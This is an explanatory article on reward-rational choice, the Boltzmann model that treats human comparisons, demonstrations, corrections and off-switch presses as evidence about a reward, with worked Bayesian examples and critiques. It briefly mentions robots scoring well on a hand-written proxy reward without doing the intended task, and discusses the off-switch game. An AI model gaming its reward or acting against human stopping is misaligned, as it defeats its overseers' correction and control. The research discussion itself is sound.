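# Reward-rational choice: when human feedback can be read as a choice that serves a reward, and when it cannot

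## How a human signal becomes evidence about a reward

Reward-rational choice is a model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Researchers in robotics and machine learning use it to build systems that infer what a person wants from signals such as an answer to a question, a demonstration of a task, a push on a robot's arm or a press of the off switch. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) named the model and gave it its general form in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat each signal as a choice among options, and assume that people tend to choose the option that best serves their wishes, though not always.

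The model uses two concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to score as highly as it can. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions a robot or AI system goes through, such as a route across a room, a stretch of play in a video game, or, for a chatbot, the text of a reply. A reward function is a rule that gives each trajectory a number, higher for better. Many algorithms can search for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, but someone has to supply the function.

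The hard part is writing down the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that is to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which formula would work. A designer can try a simple formula that roughly captures the task, but the robot will then often score well on it without doing what the designer wanted. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for learning from several kinds of feedback at once, still starts from the observation that small errors in a hand-written reward can lead to unsafe behaviour.

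The true reward function represents what the person wants, and the system cannot observe it. The proxy reward is what a designer writes down, and it may differ from the true reward. Reward learning is the attempt to infer the true reward from what people do.

One long-standing way to learn a reward from a person uses demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, so that a person who can perform the task need only perform it. Another way is to have a person compare two pieces of behaviour and pick the better one, which works even for tasks the person can judge but cannot perform. Comparisons are the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for fitting language models to human judgments. Each line of work had its own assumptions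 about the person. Jeon, Milli and Dragan noticed that a single set of assumptions would cover both, along with many other signals.

### From options to probabilities

A robot is crossing a living room on a path that runs close to a vase, and the person watching presses the off switch. Nobody has told the robot about vases, so it must work out how the press should change its estimate of what the person wants.

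The model starts with an option set, C, which contains everything the person could have chosen. The set is explicit if somebody showed the person the options, as when the person sees two clips on a screen and picks the better one. It is implicit if the system has to guess the options. Under this model, a person who demonstrates a route across the room has chosen it from all the possible routes. For the off switch, the system guesses only two options, pressing it or leaving the robot alone. Implicit sets are convenient because no screen could display every route and the person does the searching without being asked. They are also risky because the system may guess the wrong set.

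Reward functions score trajectories, so a press has no reward of its own. It gets one through the grounding, written ψ, which maps each option to the trajectory it stands for. Jeon and colleagues map a press to the trajectory in which the robot follows its path up to that moment and then stays put until time runs out. Leaving the robot alone maps to the whole planned path. When an option could lead to any of several trajectories, the grounding is a probability distribution over them, and their average reward replaces the single reward.

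The last ingredient is a rule for how people choose. In the Boltzmann rule, the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of β times its reward:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in the set C, so the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential form is justified as the least committal distribution for a person who settles for good enough. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always picking the best option.

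Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the formula's choice probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator, so choices can't reveal where the zero of the reward scale lies. Choices also can't separate the size of the rewards from β, since the formula depends only on their product. A careful person with mild preferences can therefore make the same choices as a careless person with strong ones. The formula also implies that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This is a substantive claim about people, and much of what follows depends on it.

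With only two options, A and B, the rule simplifies:

P(A | r) = exp(β · r(A)) / (exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to turn paired comparisons into scores. Elo ratings in chess are similar. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other, and here the gap between two rewards predicts how often a person prefers one trajectory to the other. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips. They took a clip's reward to be the sum of the rewards of its steps, and trained a neural network until the formula's probabilities matched the recorded answers as closely as possible.

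RLHF for language models does the same with two replies to one prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry loss as the most common objective for training a reward model, but warns that the labels are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, on which two reasonable annotators may disagree. The Bradley-Terry formula also implies that the chance of an error approaches zero as the gap in reward widens, while real raters keep making mistakes at some constant rate. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters choose at random, with equal odds, 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any answer at 95%.

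### From a choice to a belief

The choice rule runs from reward to behaviour. Reward learning has to go the other way, and Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / Σ P(c | r′) · P(r′)

Here P(r) is the prior, the probability the system assigned to a candidate reward function r before the signal, and the sum runs over all candidates r′. The result is the posterior, the system's probabilities over possible true rewards after it receives the signal.

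The vase example is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose there are two hypotheses. If the vase matters to the person, the planned path is worth −2. If it does not, the path is worth +1, because the robot gets where it is going. Stopping is worth 0 under both hypotheses, β is 1, and each hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5.

If the vase matters, the probability of a press is exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−2)) = 1 / 1.135 = 0.881. If it does not, the probability is exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(1)) = 1 / 3.718 = 0.269. The posterior that the vase matters is therefore

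(0.881 × 0.5) / (0.881 × 0.5 + 0.269 × 0.5) = 0.77.

So a single press raises the robot's odds from even to a little better than three to one. The press isn't conclusive, because under this model people with no interest in the vase would press more than a quarter of the time. If the person had left the robot alone, the same calculation would have lowered the probability to 0.14.

The posterior depends heavily on the inputs. If the robot began with a probability of only 0.1 that the vase matters, it would end at 0.27 and still treat the vase as probably unimportant. With even odds but β = 0.1, the press barely changes the robot's estimate, and the posterior is 0.54. With β = 5 it is 0.993. The press doesn't determine β, so a system that assumes a very careful person will draw a very confident conclusion from the same evidence. The zero for stopping also comes from outside the press, as part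 of the grounding, along with the assumption that a robot standing still in the middle of the room doesn't inconvenience the person.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced this way of reading the off switch. In the game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. With the numbers above, acting at once has an expected reward of −0.5 and switching off has 0. If the robot proposes the path and waits, the person allows it with probability 0.119 when the vase matters and 0.731 when it does not, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.119 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0.731 × 1, or about 0.25. Waiting is best because the person's decision carries information that the robot lacks.

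Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person waiting is never worse than the alternatives. With a person who errs, it depends on how uncertain the robot is and how bad the errors are. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red button. (In that paper β measures noise, so that 0 means perfect rationality. Here and in most of the later literature it is the other way round.)

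Real problems are usually too large for this calculation to be done exactly, because the choice rule for a demonstration sums over every possible trajectory and the posterior sums over every possible reward function. Many systems instead find a single best-fitting reward function, usually a neural network, and don't compute a posterior. Baur and colleagues approximate the posterior with a network that outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each state, so the system keeps some record of where its reward estimates are uncertain.

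There is also a drastic simplification. As β grows without limit, only the best options keep any probability, and a choice turns into a set of inequalities:

r(ψ(c)) ≥ r(ψ(c′)) for every c′ in C

Any reward function that violates one of these constraints is ruled out. In the living room, a press now means that stopping is at least as good as the path. The hypothesis under which the path is worth +1 violates this constraint, so the robot concludes with certainty that the vase matters.

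When the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the time taken and the distance kept from fragile objects, each inequality divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a rug and a goal. A comparison between two routes that both end at the goal rules out rewards that favor walking over the rug, but does not determine the value of the goal. A demonstration rules out more, because the routes the person passed over include some that never reach the goal. Treating choices as inequalities makes computation faster and proofs simpler, but one mistake by the person can rule out the true reward, and later evidence cannot restore it. With a finite β, the mistake would only make the true reward less probable.

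### The same recipe for other signals

Adding a new signal to the model requires naming only its option set and its grounding, since the formula stays the same. The table follows Jeon and colleagues, who went through the existing literature this way.

| Signal | Option set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | Each trajectory stands for itself |
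| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the pushed position |
| Off switch | Press, or leave alone | Press: the path so far, then standing still. Leave alone: the planned trajectory |
| Language | Every instruction the person might have given | All trajectories that fit the words, with equal probability |
| Praise and punishment | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did. −1: what the person had expected it to do |
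| State of the world | Every state the surroundings could have been in | All past human behaviour that ends in that state, with equal probability |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | The behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment |

Comparisons are in the top row because their option set is recorded and their grounding is trivial. In lower rows, the two right-hand columns are increasingly conjecture. For example, no instrument records the trajectory a disappointed person had expected, or the instructions a person considered before speaking.

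Language shows how much the option set can affect what a robot infers. "Keep out of the water" fits three dry routes to the goal, and it also fits standing still. Taken literally, the instruction gives the robot no reason to move. Now suppose the option set also contains "stay where you are", which only standing still satisfies. Suppose too that the person either wants the goal reached by a dry route (each dry route is worth 1, standing still 0) or wants the robot to stay put (the reverse), and that β is 1. Under the first hypothesis, the average rewards of the two instructions are 0.75 and 0, and the person says "keep out of the water" with probability 0.68. Under the second, they are 0.25 and 1, and the probability is 0.32. Starting from even odds, the robot becomes 68% confident that it should get moving, because the person could have said "stay where you are" and didn't. Linguists call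 such reasoning pragmatic, and Jeon and colleagues point out that their treatment of language coincides with a standard model of it, the rational speech acts model.

Corrections show that one signal can have two defensible option sets. In the table, the person chooses among all possible pushes, so a push of five centimetres is evidence that five was better than three or eight. But one can also suppose that there are only two options, the robot's planned trajectory and the corrected one. The push then shows only that the corrected trajectory is better than the planned one. Jeon and colleagues list this second reading as a separate signal, "improvement". *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-option reading for corrections in general. So does *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang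 and Fitzgerald, 2026), which uses 876 corrections from 120 people and explicitly does not assume that the corrected path is the one the person would have liked best. The two-option reading seems safer, because few people who push a robot arm out of the way have weighed the exact distance. However, it yields only one inequality per correction, while the other reading yields many.

In the table, a demonstration is one choice among whole trajectories, but Larian and colleagues, like Baur and colleagues, treat it as a series of choices, one at each step. The probability of an action is then proportional to the exponential of β times its long-run value, which is the total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards.

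The signals in the final two rows are the least like ordinary choices. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that people have usually arranged a robot's surroundings to their liking before it arrives. If a carpet lies across the shortest way to the door and shows no footprints, people have presumably been walking around it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designer's written reward as evidence about the true reward, good for the environment the designer had in mind but open to doubt elsewhere.

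Jeon and colleagues say they had to modify the original methods for the off switch, for praise and punishment, and for the state of the world to fit them into the table. For the state of the world, the original method adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present state. The version in the table averages the rewards of those histories and then exponentiates the average, which does not always give the same answer. It is a mathematical discovery that so many signals can take this form, but it does not show that the form accurately describes the people who send them. It may do so for some signals and not for others.

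### Several signals at once

A person who lives with a robot will give it more than one kind of feedback. In the model, each signal has its own option set, grounding and β, and for any candidate reward the probability of seeing all the signals is the product of their separate probabilities.

Suppose that after the press, the robot in the living room asks the person to choose between the original path and a detour that avoids the vase, and the person picks the detour. Let the detour be worth 0.5 whether or not the vase matters. The probability of that answer is 0.924 if the vase matters (a gap of 2.5 in favour of the detour) and 0.378 if it does not (a gap of 0.5 against it). Multiplying these by the probabilities of the press gives 0.814 and 0.102, so the posterior probability that the vase matters rises from 0.77 to 0.89. The final posterior would be the same if the answer had come before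 the press.

When β is very large, multiplying amounts to keeping only the rewards that pass every test. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distance from a table and from a person. They begin with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. A designer's proxy reward, which gives the right motion in two training environments, eliminates many of them, but the rest still produce different motions in two new environments. After an improved trajectory and then one comparison eliminate more, every remaining candidate produces the right motion in all four environments. The example shows how well different kinds of feedback can work together, but it is weak evidence about people because the human answers follow from a true reward that the researchers had fixed in advance.

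Signals also differ in how much they contribute and when. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found in 2020 that it was best to ask for demonstrations early, when the system knew little, and comparisons later, for fine adjustment. Larian and colleagues have since found a similar pattern by studying the inequalities that each signal implies. With five queries of each type, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, because each one implies many inequalities while a comparison, a correction or a stop implies just one. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the least ambiguity, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops, because comparisons can eventually rank any trajectory against any other, including pairs that no sensible demonstrator would produce.

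This multiplication assumes that the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true reward is given, knowing one signal doesn't help predict another. The assumption could fail if the person presses the off switch, the robot restarts, and the person presses again. Two independent presses would justify a posterior of 0.91, but if the same fright caused both, the second adds nothing and the posterior should stay at 0.77. Multiplying ten presses in the same way would give odds of more than 100,000 to 1 that the vase matters, even if all ten had a single cause unrelated to vases.

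Researchers usually assume, without arguing for it, that the signals are independent given the reward. Jeon and colleagues state this as a condition under which multiplying their likelihoods is correct. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), which combines several proxy rewards written for different environments, calls it "a reasonable simplifying assumption". Baur and colleagues state it without argument. The assumption is probably harmless when the signals come from different occasions and concern different things. It seems much less safe when thousands of comparisons come from annotators who all read the same guidelines, because a misleading sentence in those guidelines would tilt every answer in the same direction, and multiplying the likelihoods would treat each answer as independent evidence.

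The product also ignores how people choose which kind of feedback to give when they are free to correct the robot, talk to it or switch it off. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice and model it by applying the same rule to the kinds of feedback, with a separate β. Someone who switches the robot off when they could have pushed it gently has presumably seen a problem that a push would not fix.

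The probabilistic approach nevertheless has a practical appeal. Many earlier systems added up a separate training loss for each type of feedback and relied on the engineer to choose the weights. Baur and colleagues present the product of likelihoods as a way to eliminate these weights. It does remove the explicit weights, but every likelihood still contains a β or something like it, and whoever sets the β for presses relative to the β for comparisons decides how much each counts.

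### The model in 2026

Six years after the original paper, the model is still the default. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, call the Boltzmann assumption the "standard model of human decision-making", citing the 2020 paper. Larian and colleagues adopt the whole framework, including option sets and groundings. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses the Boltzmann rule for demonstrations, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry form for comparisons between robot trajectories. This continued use shows that the model is easy to work with and that no other model has replaced it, but it is not evidence that people really choose this way.

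Most of the recent changes concern β. Horter and colleagues object that RLHF normally treats β as a constant, which assumes that every annotator is equally reliable on every question. They lower it for comparisons where a language model judge flags a possible cognitive bias. *Asking Smarter Questions* gives each feature of the trajectory its own β and resets these values for every question. A value of zero means that the person ignored that feature. Wang and Fitzgerald change the curve instead, replacing Bradley-Terry's logistic function with the cumulative normal distribution. This makes little practical difference because the two curves are nearly the same once rescaled. All three papers keep the central idea that people are more likely to choose better options.

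Baur and colleagues apply the Boltzmann rule to comparisons and demonstrations, but they model a stop as an event that could happen at any step rather than as a choice between two trajectories. The chance that the person intervenes at each step grows with the amount by which the robot's actions so far have fallen short of the best available. The evidence then includes both the moment of the stop and all the earlier moments at which the person could have stopped the robot and did not.

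## What it means to call behaviour rational for a reward

When a person presses a robot's off switch, the Boltzmann rule treats the press as the option that probably has the higher reward. Someone who uses the rule could be making any of three claims. The psychological claim is that people actually choose this way, making fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. The statistical claim is more modest. It says that, however people actually choose, the rule is the description of an imperfect chooser that assumes the least. The claim about values is that a machine should pursue, on a person's behalf, the reward function that best explains that person's behaviour.

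Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. A transport economist who forecasts how many commuters will take the bus needs the psychological claim but not the claim about values, because the forecast is just as accurate even if the commuters would be happier cycling. A robot that infers a reward and then acts on it does need the claim about values.

As psychology, the rule has a mixed record. Even critics such as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, grant that noisy rationality fits various sets of human data better than the methods it replaced. But the rule has implausible consequences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critique of treating human values as preferences, point out that it obeys the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so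 the relative odds of two options don't depend on what else is on offer. Suppose a person is indifferent between a robot's path past the vase and a detour, so the rule gives each a probability of one half. Adding a second detour that differs from the first by a few centimetres lowers the probability of the path past the vase to one third, although most people would still see a choice between going near the vase and staying away from it. Random-utility models, in which people maximise a reward with random disturbances added, can avoid this result by letting the two detours share a disturbance.

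Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the more basic objection that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways that no amount of random noise can describe. The psychological claim is therefore false as a general law of human choice, though it could still be close enough to the truth for a particular signal.

### The least committal chooser

Jeon and colleagues base their own argument on the statistical claim, which they derive in an appendix. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. They formalize this by saying that the person's expected reward falls short of the best available reward, r_max, by some amount ε.

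Many probability distributions over the options have the same shortfall. To choose among them, they take the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. The reasoning is that any less even distribution would contain information about the person that the modeller doesn't have. For a finite option set, the problem is to

maximise −Σ p(c) log p(c), subject to Σ p(c) = 1 and Σ p(c) · r(ψ(c)) = r_max − ε.

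The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here λ and β, and sets the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero:

−log p(c) − 1 − λ + β · r(ψ(c)) = 0

So log p(c) equals β times the reward plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the Boltzmann rule, and the constant becomes the denominator that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β is the multiplier on the shortfall.

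Unless all the options are equally good, expected reward rises with β, so each value of ε has exactly one β, and β falls as ε grows. As ε approaches zero, β grows without limit. When ε equals the loss from choosing at random, β is 0. For larger ε, β is negative, and the person picks bad options more often than chance would. When ε equals the whole gap between the best and worst options (the appendix prints this gap with its sign reversed), the person always picks the worst. Jeon and colleagues call such a person anti-rational.

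A small example shows how much the entropy step adds. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 1 and 2, and a person's choices are worth 1.5 on average, so ε is 0.5. At least three kinds of chooser fit this.

| Chooser | Worst route | Middle route | Best route | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the worst route and doesn't mind which of the others it is | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| Sometimes mistakes the worst route for the best | 0.250 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.56 |
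| Follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.83 | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 | 0.90 |

The Boltzmann chooser has the highest entropy, as the theorem requires, but entropy here measures what the modeller doesn't know, so the person's real errors may take a different form. The person in the top row is the closest to what Simon described, since they accept anything above a threshold. Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent holds only if satisficing means having a certain average shortfall.

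With only two options of unequal worth, the shortfall alone fixes both probabilities, so the derivation adds nothing. Any error rate between zero and one half corresponds to some positive β. Comparisons and the off switch are both cases of this kind. The real content of the model in these cases is the assumption that β stays the same from one choice to another, which the derivation doesn't supply.

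To see why, suppose the person in the living room always loses 0.25 on average. If the vase doesn't matter, the options differ by 1, so the person errs a quarter of the time and β is 1.10. If it does matter, they differ by 2, so the person errs an eighth of the time and β is 0.97, which is close to the first value. But if two options differ by only 0.4, losing 0.25 on average means picking the worse one 62.5% of the time, which requires a negative β. If they differ by 0.2, nobody could lose that much. So a constant shortfall is not a sensible model of a person across many choices. A constant β may be more sensible, but it adds an assumption about how errors change with the difference between options, which only data about people could support.

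The statistical claim therefore supports a reasonable default for a modeller who knows how large someone's errors are but nothing about their form. A modeller who knows something about the form, for instance that people confuse two buttons that look alike, has no reason to keep the default.

### Reward and irrationality

The claim about values has a difficulty that would remain even if the system could predict everything a person does. Armstrong and Mindermann model the person as a pair, a planner p and a reward function R. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion, and it turns the reward function into a policy, a rule that gives the person's action in every state. The observer sees only this policy, p(R).

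Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. A reader could fairly call this a trick, but the most troublesome case is less contrived. A rational person, who always does what is best for their reward R, behaves identically in every situation to an anti-rational person, who always does what is worst for their reward −R.

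The Boltzmann rule has this ambiguity because its probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward. In the living room, a person with β = 1 for whom the path is worth −2 presses the switch with probability 0.881, and so does a person with β = −1 for whom the path is worth +2. The first wants the vase protected and the second wants the robot to carry on, but an observer can't tell which is which from any record of their presses.

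Reward learning has other ambiguities, and most are milder. The unknown zero of the reward scale is harmless, and others shrink when the observer sees the person act in more environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states, an inferred reward will transfer to a new environment even when the observer can't fully determine it. Seeing more environments doesn't resolve the flipped sign, because the anti-rational person still behaves like the rational one in each of them.

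Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible policy. They use an earlier result on corrupted reward signals to show that a system that can't rule out any reward function risks at least half of the worst possible regret. Let V be the expected total reward of the system's policy under R, and let V_max and V_min be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could get. If R is the true reward, the regret is V_max − V. If −R is the true reward, it is V − V_min. The two always add up to V_max − V_min, which is the worst possible regret, so at least one of them is half of that or more. When the path is worth either −2 or +2, a robot risks a regret of 2 whether it stops or goes. Tossing a coin guarantees an expected regret of 1, and no policy can guarantee less.

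When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails for pairs of planner and reward. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. In any pair that fits the person, feeding the reward to the planner generates the person's policy, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest such pair. A few extra symbols then turn the policy into an absurd pair that also fits. One such pair has a planner that just follows the policy and a reward that is zero everywhere, so the person wants nothing. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, so the person is perfect. Both are about as short as any pair that fits can be. A realistic account of someone's wants and failings would have to cover much more, such as why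 irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this account would be longer, so a preference for simplicity would select against it.

This last step, which they label a conjecture, is the weak one. The shortest available description of something can still be very long. Human behaviour presumably comes from wants and limitations working together, so the shortest program that reproduces it may well include both. The argument may also prove too much. A theory that took the complete list of events in the universe as its initial conditions, and added laws of physics that do nothing, would match every observation ever made, yet few people would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics. The two cases differ, though, because a physicist who only wants predictions can use either theory,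 while a system that will pursue the reward needs the division between reward and planner to be right.

This objection does not rule out the pair in which the planner and the reward are both negated. Negating both takes only a few symbols, and so does negating them back, so neither pair can be much shorter than the other. Which pair is slightly shorter may depend on the programming language.

### What modest assumptions can do

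Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring a reward from behaviour is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree in these judgments. Since behaviour alone can't support the judgments, people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a mistake.

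Some of these assumptions are weak. Requiring β to be positive rules out the anti-rational person, and nearly every system in the literature does this without comment. Hardly anyone would object, but it is still an assumption about people, and no data from the off switch could establish it.

Even when β is positive, the inference can mistake a person's failures for preferences. Suppose someone plans every evening to go running and stays in bed every morning. One hypothesis is that running is better for this person by 1, another is that bed is better by 1, and β is 1. Each missed run multiplies the odds in favour of bed by 2.72. After ten missed runs the odds have grown by a factor of about 22,000, and the system assigns nearly all its probability to the hypothesis that the person doesn't want to run. The person may disagree. The inference predicts tomorrow morning very well, but it can't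 establish what the person wants, because it assumes that every failure is a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann criticise the economic idea of revealed preference for the same reason, since failing to reach a goal doesn't show that the person wanted to fail.

Researchers have looked for assumptions that narrow down the reward further. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) does not require the person to act well from the start. It assumes that they learn to do so over time, like someone who is still finding out what they like. This also determines the sign of the reward, because the person is assumed to improve in the direction of the true reward. Another approach is to learn the planner from examples in which the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes work of this kind and warns that even after a researcher has chosen a class of planners,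 small errors in the planner can badly distort the inferred reward.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour resource rationality, the view that many apparent errors are a sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. A system that assumes this can expect people to err when a decision takes a lot of thought, and can give more weight to choices they made after long deliberation. They suggest that such a model "may avoid" the identification problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, but thought it extremely difficult to carry out and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's goals. That objection applies to versions that explain a bias as optimal for our ancestors, and has less force against a model that only adds a penalty for thinking time. But nobody in this exchange has proved that such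 a penalty is enough to identify the reward, and the runner who stays in bed doesn't seem to be short of time to think.

When a system has no further assumptions to rely on, it can sometimes experiment. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs, like a gambler facing several slot machines. The observer sees which machine the user plays but not what it pays. Suppose a biased user notices every win but also mistakes half of all losses for wins. A machine that pays 40% of the time then seems to pay 70%. Biechy and colleagues compare this user with an unbiased user whose machine really pays 70%. They prove that if the two start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, their actions have identical probabilities however long the observer watches, so no test based on actions alone can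 tell them apart better than guessing.

Biechy and colleagues have the observer force a run of losses on one machine and then watch the user's next choice. An unbiased user gives up on the machine, but a user with a strong enough confirmation bias keeps playing, because they discount bad news about a machine they already trust. The paper calculates how many forced losses are enough for any desired error rate. The method works only for biases that depend on what the user already believes, and it can fail for a fixed distortion. Whether passive observation could ever detect confirmation bias remains an open question. The results also assume a particular learning rule for the user, and the observer has to falsify the user's outcomes, which few people would welcome from a system meant to learn what they want.

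### Whether there is a true reward to find

There may be no true reward to find, at least not as a finished function that the person already has.

Suppose an assistant asks a person what they want, and the person answers "money" and confirms it when asked if they are sure. If the person is reporting a complete reward function, the assistant should go and make money. But the person may instead have many partial pictures of the world, each with clear preferences that hold in familiar situations, and any overall reward would have to be put together from these. "Money" is then shorthand for what money usually brings, and asking again only gets the same answer. An assistant that expected this would ask about unfamiliar cases, such as having a fortune that buys nothing and earns everyone's contempt. This assistant and one that took the answer as complete would do equally well on many everyday tasks,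 but their results would differ when a system pushes a stated preference far beyond the situations the person had in mind.

Even complete preferences might not be expressible as a reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that is given at each step and depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state). In one example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the robot's state is only its position, no such reward makes the four policies that do this better than all the others.

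In a domestic version of another of their examples, someone wants fish on exactly one of two evenings and pasta on the other, and doesn't mind which comes first. If the reward for each evening depends only on that evening's meal, the total for fish then pasta plus the total for pasta then fish equals the total for fish twice plus the total for pasta twice, because both sums contain the same four numbers. So the two mixed plans can't both score higher than the two repetitive ones. The remedy is to include the previous evening's meal in the state, or to give a reward to the two evenings as a whole.

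Abel and colleagues also sampled random tasks in small environments, where a task was a set of acceptable policies, and found that in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. This is a problem for learning a reward in one environment and using it in another.

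How far this affects reward-rational choice depends on the version. Jeon and colleagues define a reward over whole trajectories, which can easily rank one evening of fish above two. But many systems add up rewards step by step, as Christiano and colleagues did for video clips in 2017, and these have the same limitation unless their states include enough history. Using whole trajectories has a different drawback, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate with a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. If any reward over sequences is allowed, it could give 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. Such a reward fits the purchases perfectly but doesn't help predict what the shopper will want next week. Allowing a wider range of rewards makes it possible to describe more people correctly, but it also makes the right description harder to identify.

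Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and question whether a single number can represent what people care about. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to one with material security but no political freedom. A person may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher income in one country should decide the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. The Boltzmann rule cannot represent this, because any two rewards are either equal or one is higher. A system that saw such people split evenly would infer equal rewards and then predict that a modest sum could sway them.

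They also argue that preferences derive from more basic values. People evaluate options under several distinct values, such as honesty or beauty, and weigh these against each other as far as they can before deciding. The resulting preference may differ in another context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward learning is unsuitable beyond narrow tasks and contexts in which people are willing to trade off their values. Their paper is a broad review that makes many arguments briefly and doesn't test its alternatives against reward learning, but the restriction seems right. A person can usually say how much delay a safer route past a vase is worth. The further a system's task moves from such trade-offs, the less reason there is to think that a true reward exists for it to infer.

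### Four conditions on a signal

When a reviewer asked whether people are really Boltzmann-rational, Jeon and colleagues replied that the assumption had been useful but was also wrong, "at least when applied naively". They argued that a person who seems irrational may be choosing sensibly under different assumptions. The person may have a different idea of how the robot moves, see different things or plan fewer steps ahead. A better model of the person can include these differences without changing the form of the choice rule. They added that a system might detect a bad model of the person when no reward function explains the choices well.

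This is a good defence of the framework, but it doesn't remove the identification problem. Each feature added to the model of the person gives another way to explain the same behaviour, so the reward can become harder to identify as the psychology gets more realistic. Poor fit is also an unreliable warning sign, because the anti-rational person's choices fit the wrong reward perfectly, and so do those of the runner who stays in bed. Even when the fit is poor, a system that estimates β can attribute it to the person's carelessness.

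We therefore have to decide for each signal whether the inference is safe. The model can be wrong about the person in four ways, and each gives a condition that the signal must meet.

1. The system knows the options. If the robot also has a pause button and the person knows about it, a press of the off switch means that stopping was better than pausing as well as better than carrying on. A system that leaves the pause button out will misjudge what the press shows.

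2. The grounding is right. The system may take a press to mean that the robot should stand still until time runs out, when the person only wanted a minute to move the vase.

3. The person judges the consequences correctly, apart from random error. Someone who believes that the robot is about to hit the vase will press the switch even if the planned path clears it by half a metre. The rationality parameter allows for slips of the hand, but a mistaken belief produces the same press every time.

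4. The person gives the signal because of the reward and not for another purpose. People also switch off a robot because the phone is ringing, or to show a visitor how the button works. Such a press carries no information about the path.

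## Comparisons: the signal that leaves least to guess

Suppose the robot in the living room shows the person two clips, one of the path close to the vase and one of the detour, and asks which is better. Comparisons like this are the best case for reward-rational choice, because the system's designers can arrange in advance for most of the four conditions to hold.

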